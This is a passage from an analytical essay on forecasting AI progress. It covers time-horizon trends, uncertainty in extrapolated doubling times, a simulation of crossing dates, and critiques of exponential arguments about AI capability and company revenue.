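The results probably make trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. Someone forecasting partway through a trend can't drop it from the sample later if it stalls. Trends did sometimes break in the data they kept, and the measured errors include those breaks.

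*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction by similar amounts. An AI forecaster who gets the same date from a calendar trend and a compute trend should therefore be wary of counting them as two separate pieces of evidence.

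### What this implies for a series as short as AI's

METR's series covers about seven years, and its faster stretch only about three. Splitting those years into quarters doesn't help much, because it makes m and τ four times as large and the variance of each shock a quarter as large, which leaves the result of the formula the same. The error in the drift shrinks only as the record gets longer, and nobody can speed that up.

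K can be estimated roughly from the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-4, o1, GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for the unequal gaps between their releases. This gives a drift of 2.1 doublings a year and a K of about one doubling for a one-year step. Part of that K is measurement error, and the models took different versions of METR's tests. Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and volatility would suggest a K of about 1.6 doublings, but only if it holds for technologies that improve faster than any in their data.

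With K at one doubling, the standard deviation of a forecast, in doublings, is

| Years ahead | Seven years of data | Three years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the forecast. Three years ahead, even with the longer record, that range runs from about 17 times too high to 17 times too low. If squared errors are twice as large for AI as well, the table's figures rise by another 40%.

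A forecaster who uses only the three years since 2024 faces more uncertainty than the right-hand column suggests. The correction for estimating K has m − 3 in its denominator, so with three yearly steps (m = 3) the expected squared error is infinite. The forecast's median is still meaningful, but three changes are too few to show how rare a very large miss would be.

### Combining the inputs by simulation

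A simulation shows how likely different combinations of inputs are, which varying one input at a time does not. It draws every uncertain input at random, calculates the horizon on a chosen date, repeats this many times and counts how often the horizon is above the threshold. Below, τ is the number of years after September 2026, and normal() draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

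```
repeat 100,000 times:
    start  = log2(40) + 1.1 × normal()
    rate   = 2.5 + 0.6 × normal()
    u      = uniform(0, 1)
    break  = 3 × u / (1 − u)
    growth = rate × min(τ, break) + (rate / 2) × max(τ − break, 0)
    level  = start + growth + 1.0 × √τ × normal()
    count the run if level ≥ log2(threshold × gap)
probability = runs counted / 100,000
```

The first line spreads the starting horizon over roughly 12 to 270 hours, treating the range as symmetrical for simplicity. The rate is in doublings a year. Its centre, 2.5, is about midway between the two published rates (1.7 and 3.3), and its spread of 0.6 is K/√m with three years of data. The "break" line draws the number of years until the pace changes, using the age rule for a three-year-old trend. After a break, the growth rate halves. The last random term is the sum of the shocks. The gap is 1 for METR's tasks and 30 for real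 work.

| Threshold | By September 2027 | By September 2028 | By September 2030 | By September 2032 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours on METR's tasks | 57% | 85% | 96% | 99% | August 2027 |
| 2,000 hours on METR's tasks | 2% | 29% | 75% | 90% | May 2029 |
| 2,000 hours of real work | 0% | under 1% | 25% | 56% | March 2032 |

For 2,000 hours on METR's tasks, the middle 80% of crossing dates runs from early 2028 to autumn 2032. Trying two doubling times gave a much narrower range, from May 2028 to the end of 2029.

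If the trend had no breaks, we wouldn't need to simulate. The horizon's logarithm would follow a bell curve on every date, so we could calculate the chance of being above the threshold directly from its mean and variance. Farmer and Lafond use this method to calculate when solar panels would become cheaper than an imaginary rival that starts at a third of their price and never improves. Adding noise to the rival's price widens the range of possible dates but doesn't change the date when the chance reaches 50%.

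Without breaks in the trend, the three 50% dates would be July 2027, December 2028 and December 2030. Allowing for a slowdown delays the nearest date by one month and the furthest by nearly 16 months.

Halving the rate at every break is pessimistic, because the age rule also covers speed-ups. The most recent candidate for a break, the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, was a speed-up. If every break doubled the rate instead, the 50% date for 2,000 hours on METR's tasks would be August 2028. A forecaster who expects both speed-ups and slowdowns should also draw the direction of each break at random.

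In the simulation, the main source of error also depends on the target. Leaving breaks aside, the starting horizon accounts for about half the variance at the 50% date for 167 hours, and the rate for an eighth. For 2,000 hours of real work, the starting horizon accounts for 7% and the rate for over 60%. Better measurement of today's models would therefore make the 167-hour forecast much more precise but barely improve the forecast for 2,000 hours of real work.

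The percentages are only as accurate as the lines used to calculate them. The code assumes the gap is constant and the errors are independent. If METR's hardest tasks are easier than their stated lengths suggest, the starting horizon and the growth rate are both too high, and each of these makes the dates too early.

### How dated forecasts have done

In March 2025, METR projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. That period hasn't begun, but progress is well ahead of the projection. The best model in March 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives 6.5 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours. At either of the doubling times used above, the trend would reach 167 hours about a year or more before late 2028.

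That miss is less surprising under the random walk. With six years of data and K at one doubling, the standard deviation of a 19-month forecast is 1.4 doublings, and the miss was 2.6 doublings. That is unusual but not extraordinary, and if squared errors are twice what the formula gives, the miss is only 1.3 standard deviations. Infobae also gave a rate for 2024 alone, a doubling every three months. Extending that rate gives 79 hours, twice the actual figure, whereas the forecast from the longer record was too low.

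Other forecasts overestimated progress. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025 compared with 210 historically. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The fast scenario had overestimated the August 2025 horizon by nearly two doublings, but its date for reaching 8 hours was at most half a year too early.

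Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 has the clearest form because it gave a measure, a date and a spread (a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles). Cotra revisited it in Planned Obsolescence after Opus 4.6 came out, looking at the tasks the model had solved instead of relying on the 12-hour estimate for it. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

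GPT-6 Astra had reached Cotra's original 80th percentile by September, with more than three months left in the year. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches about 78 hours at the end of December. So the first forecast was probably too low and the revision may be too high, though an estimate as uncertain as GPT-6 Astra's could easily be above or below 100 hours. Cotra had also guessed that METR would struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year, but METR published a harder suite, TH2, in November.

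Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions for a score or a prize, have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, which they had expected around 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' models reached it in July 2025.

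### Reading a hit or a miss

The February example is only weak evidence for the four-month doubling time, even though that rate predicted the 40-hour result to the nearest hour. The two measured horizons are so uncertain that a result of 40 hours was only about 1.1 times as likely under the four-month rate as under the seven-month one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the faster one a probability of about 53%. The longer run of models since 2024 is better evidence for the faster rate.

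A missed forecast can be equally weak evidence. One outcome in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, so Cotra's result doesn't show that the range was too narrow. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the result will barely favor a forecast of 1% over Cotra's, because the two forecasts gave it not happening a 99% and a 90% chance. The Olympiad result is more informative because the forecasters had called it very unlikely, and the experts had given it about four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

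Some forecasts can't be scored. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". This forecast has a date but no probability, and there is no agreed way to tell whether an intelligence explosion has happened. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. That prediction is easier to judge, but it still needs a number for how much growth would slow.

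Judging whether a forecaster's ranges are the right width takes many forecasts. If someone's 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, it takes about 16 independent forecasts before the expected shortfall is as large as two standard deviations of chance variation. Farmer and Lafond had data on 53 technologies. Forecasts of AI time horizons all depend on the same few models, so one strong release makes many of them too low at once, and a dozen misses from 2026 may provide little more evidence than a single miss.

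## Checking arguments that rest on the word "exponential"

Most people come across exponential forecasts in essays, interviews and headlines, which seldom state all six items: the quantity, the time axis, the present value, the growth rate, the threshold and a reason to expect growth to last. A reader can often fill the gaps with the assumptions most favorable to the argument, then see how strong a conclusion it supports.

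### The comparison with early Covid-19

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. It compares commentary on AI with reactions to Covid-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. Schrittwieser argues that people similarly see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, or notice little difference between successive models and conclude that progress has stopped.

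The essay names two quantities, METR's time horizon and the score on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. It forecasts that models will work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one will match experts in many industries by the end of that year. It gives less support for expecting the trends to continue. Schrittwieser mainly says that a sudden stop would be surprising after years of steady growth, which is an informal version of the age rule.

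METR's numbers supported the first forecast. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, or just under 13 months at the old rate, and a trend that had lasted six years would probably last another year. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours early, in February 2026, with a horizon that Lee gives as 12 hours. But the forecast didn't include a success rate, and at 80% success the best horizon on METR's chart in mid-2026 was only 4 hours. The second forecast came true on GDPval, where GPT-5.4 scored 83% in March, according to *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay critical of such charts. Neither result shows that AI can replace the experts, because that would take evidence from their jobs.

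Experiments support the claim that people underestimate compounding. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans in late March 2020 perceived the growth of the coronavirus as linear. Warning people about the error raised their estimates and their support for social distancing.

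But the laboratory participants who underestimated the growth were wrong because the experimenters had made the series exponential. Someone who doubts that AI capability will keep doubling may understand compounding and dispute the data. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that people underestimate exponential growth less when it is plotted on a logarithmic axis, as METR's trend usually is.

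The comparison with early Covid-19 is weaker as a reason to expect AI growth to last. Infections grow exponentially because infected people infect others, which makes new infections proportional to existing ones. Epidemiologists can also count cases, and they know the ceiling is the size of the population. A thousand cases doubling every three days would reach all 47 million people in Spain in 47 days. AI has no agreed count of capability and no known ceiling, and its growth has depended largely on how much companies choose to invest. Even with a known mechanism, Castro and colleagues couldn't predict when Spain's cases would peak. Early Covid-19 shows that a low present level is a poor reason to dismiss a trend, but it doesn't show how far another trend will go.

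### What Amodei meant by the end of the exponential

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, "the end" means a level of capability that AI is approaching, although the title sounds like a prediction that progress is about to stop. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this level a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use a computer as a person does. He is surprised that the public doesn't recognize "how close we are to the end of the exponential".

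An exponential looks the same everywhere, so a claim to be near the end of one depends entirely on the threshold. Amodei supplies a threshold and gives a 90% probability of reaching it within ten years and about 50% within one to three. But he gives no quantity for measuring the distance to it. He describes models advancing from a smart high-school student to a college student and then to PhD-level and professional work, which is a ranking, so nobody can use it to count the doublings left.

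In the interview, though, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier, so the speedup had doubled every three to four months. METR's October estimates imply that AI assistance had made Anthropic's progress about 70% faster. Growth from 15–20% to 70% in eight months is a doubling about every four months. The two estimates are rough and don't measure exactly the same thing, but together they support the claim that AI's contribution to AI research was growing quickly. They don't show how large that contribution must be before Nobel-level AI exists.

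Amodei expects the trend to persist because of a hypothesis from 2017 that computing power, broad data, long training and a suitable training objective matter far more than clever techniques. As evidence, Amodei says performance is "log-linear" in training time, which means that training must be multiplied by the same factor for each equal gain in score. The argument therefore depends on training continuing to grow exponentially, and any slowdown in compute growth would weaken it.

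Amodei leaves about a 5% chance for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan and another 5% for tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Models did poorly on judgment tasks in METR's November tests, which gives some support to the second doubt. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This difficulty matters more for the forecast of one to three years than for the ten-year one, which gives developers much longer to overcome it.

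### Five thousand times GPT-4

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that advanced AI is more dangerous when it is developed in an economy devoted to growth. To show how fast AI is advancing, the paper extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and forecasts that AI will then be about 5,000 times "more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times "more capable" than GPT-5.

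The multiplication is about right. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a doubling every seven months gives a factor of about 3,200 by the start of 2030 and 10,500 by the end of that year.

The problem is the phrase "more capable". According to the supplement, the quantity is METR's time horizon at 80% success, divided by GPT-4's. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours. Under the forecast, AI will by 2030 have an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a person about two working weeks. That is an important claim, but few people would call someone who can handle a two-week project 5,000 times more capable than someone who can handle a one-minute one.

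In these units the forecast is cautious. Judging by ECI scores, the best 80% horizon in autumn 2026 was about 9 hours, 3.2 doublings short of 83 hours. The trend would reach 83 hours in summer 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in about September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, which is also Naam's objection.

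Their choice of data is harder to defend. They fitted the line to the 10 models out of 32 whose names contain "gpt". This excludes OpenAI's own o1 and o3 and includes five versions of GPT-4, so the line doesn't describe the best models of each date. A second chart shows 12 AI-related measures growing exponentially, from computing power to patents. O'Neill and colleagues chose these from the 158 measures, out of 298, that an exponential fitted reasonably well. The chart can therefore compare growth rates, but it can't show that measures of AI generally grow exponentially.

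### Scores that stop at 100%

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in early 2026 that most graphs of AI ability have the same exponential curve as METR's, and fitted exponentials to four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* replies that all four scores are percentages, so they cannot exceed 100%. His fitted curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. The essay concludes that S-curves fit the scores better, and that the charts are therefore evidence that improvement is slowing.

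The first part of the reply is correct, because a score with a maximum can't keep doubling. But the maximum belongs to the test. Suppose a score p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, an inflection point at tᵢ and an early doubling time of D. The odds of success are then

p / (1 − p) = 2^((t − tᵢ)/D)

This is an exponential with doubling time D. The S-curve in the score and the exponential in the odds describe the same results.

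| Score | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Odds of success | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The essay cites the 12-point rise on GDPval from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 as a sign of slowing, because every earlier gain was larger. But that rise, from 71% to 83%, doubled the odds from 2.4 to 4.9 in three months. Odds are also a chosen unit, so this doesn't prove that ability is growing exponentially, but it removes the essay's evidence for a slowdown on GDPval.

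The essay's argument about spending is better. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of the four tests, GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 per attempt at a medium setting, while GPT-5.4, which scored much higher, cost $8.08 per attempt at its highest setting. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using more computing power on each puzzle.

### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

This slogan denies that growth will persist, but gives no ceiling and no date. Suppose it is true of time horizons, and let K be the ceiling. If growth follows a logistic curve, the crossing of a threshold Y∗ comes later than on the pure exponential by

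delay = D · log₂(1 / (1 − Y∗/K))

| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay in doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | about two weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 12 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 24 months |

With a ceiling of 334 hours, twice METR's one-month threshold, models would reach that threshold only one doubling time later than if growth stayed exponential. A sceptic who wants to rule out a one-month horizon has to argue for a ceiling below 167 hours. Predicting a long delay instead requires a ceiling barely above 167 hours, or another reason for growth to slow, such as a shortage of compute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a specific ceiling that new models soon passed, but their claim was still more useful than the slogan because evidence could prove it wrong.

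### Revenue and the size of the world economy

AI companies' revenue is easy to count and has been growing very fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They calculate that if it tripled every year from there, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, but they call this calculation very naive.

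Other growth rates bring that date closer. A sceptic commenting on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* notes that Anthropic's revenue grew 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion, and that two more such periods would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times world output. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that the podcaster Rob Wiblin extended Anthropic's pace from early 2026.

| Growth extended | Revenue equals today's world output |
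|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace in early 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Anthropic, 300-fold every three years | 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together, tripling every year | 2032 |

The endpoint limits how long the trend can last. Either growth slows before then, or AI transforms the economy so much that today's world output is no longer the limit. You and Bye draw the same conclusion. But $105 billion is ten doublings below world output, so we can infer almost nothing from the limit about the next doubling or two. Even if AI revenue could never exceed a tenth of world output, it could triple every year for another four years.

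The sceptic replies that any growing business leads to the same absurdity, and gives the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's as an example. Its revenue rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, and the sceptic says that at this rate it would exceed the output of the United States within 30 years. That is a miscalculation, because the chain would be earning about $380 billion a year by then and would need about 60 years to overtake the American economy. The point still holds, since nobody expects that either. But Jersey Mike's growth has 60 years to slow down, while AI revenue growth has about six, so AI revenue puts a much tighter limit on how long current conditions can last.

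The same sceptic goes too far in arguing that extrapolation without a causal explanation isn't evidence at all. Nobody can pick shares by extending their recent prices, as the sceptic points out, but Farmer and Lafond extended the cost trends of 53 technologies without explaining any of them, and the errors grew roughly as their formula predicted. An explanation becomes more important as the forecast gets longer.

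Amodei treats Anthropic's revenue trend in much this way. Starting from $10 billion at the beginning of 2026, growth of tenfold a year would give $1 trillion at the end of 2027, while fivefold would give $250 billion. A company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and Amodei says that buying enough capacity for $1 trillion in revenue would bankrupt Anthropic even if revenue came to $800 billion. He also said that "the GDP is only so large" and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. But revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, when growth of tenfold a year from $9 billion would have given about $34 billion.

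*Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* uses revenue to predict when AGI will arrive. It assumes that the leading AI company's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year from $10 billion at the end of 2025, and that AGI arrives when that revenue is between $100 billion and $10 trillion. That puts AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The argument is better than most because it states a quantity, a rate and a threshold. It also has a reason for the upper limit, since if one company earned $10 trillion, the whole industry might be earning more than half of present world output. But the lower limit is circular, because the post rejects a smaller figure on the grounds that AGI in 2026 seems unlikely, and so uses a belief about the date to set the threshold that is supposed to predict the date.

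The first premise is also a strong assumption. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so for revenue to grow tenfold a year, each dollar of compute would have to bring in 2.5 times as much revenue as it did the year before.

The sceptic in the comments offered a bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. It was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, so reaching $200 billion by then would take a doubling about every six months. Tripling every year would give only about $160 billion, but the two companies' 2025 pace of 4.7-fold a year would be enough. Unlike an extrapolation to quadrillions, the bet tests the part of the trend that people disagree about.

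### Questions to ask

1. What quantity is growing, in what units, and who measures it?
2. What is on the time axis, and which models or companies does the series include?
3. What is the present value, on what date, at what success rate, and how uncertain is it?
4. What is the doubling time, and how much does it change with a different starting year?
5. What is the threshold, why does it matter, and who will judge whether AI has reached it?
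6. How many doublings remain, and what will keep growth going for that long?
7. If the conclusion is about something other than the measured quantity, what evidence connects the two?
8. What result, by what date, would count against the argument?

An argument that leaves some of these questions unanswered may still be worth repairing, but the word "exponential" can't supply any of the missing answers. People often use it as though it showed that growth is fast, that a threshold is near, that reaching it is inevitable, or that the result will be important.

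Calling a trend exponential doesn't establish how fast it is growing. In O'Neill and colleagues' data, the computing power used to train leading models doubles every 5 months and the number of new industrial robots installed in China doubles every 37 months, and both fit an exponential. Nor does it establish how soon the trend will reach a given level, which depends on how many doublings are left as well as how long each one takes. The growth isn't inevitable either, because it lasts only as long as its causes do. Amodei wouldn't stake Anthropic on two more years of a trend that had held for three. Exponential growth also isn't necessarily important. The number of AI patents granted worldwide has doubled about every 30 months since 2010, but that doesn't show whether the patents are useful.
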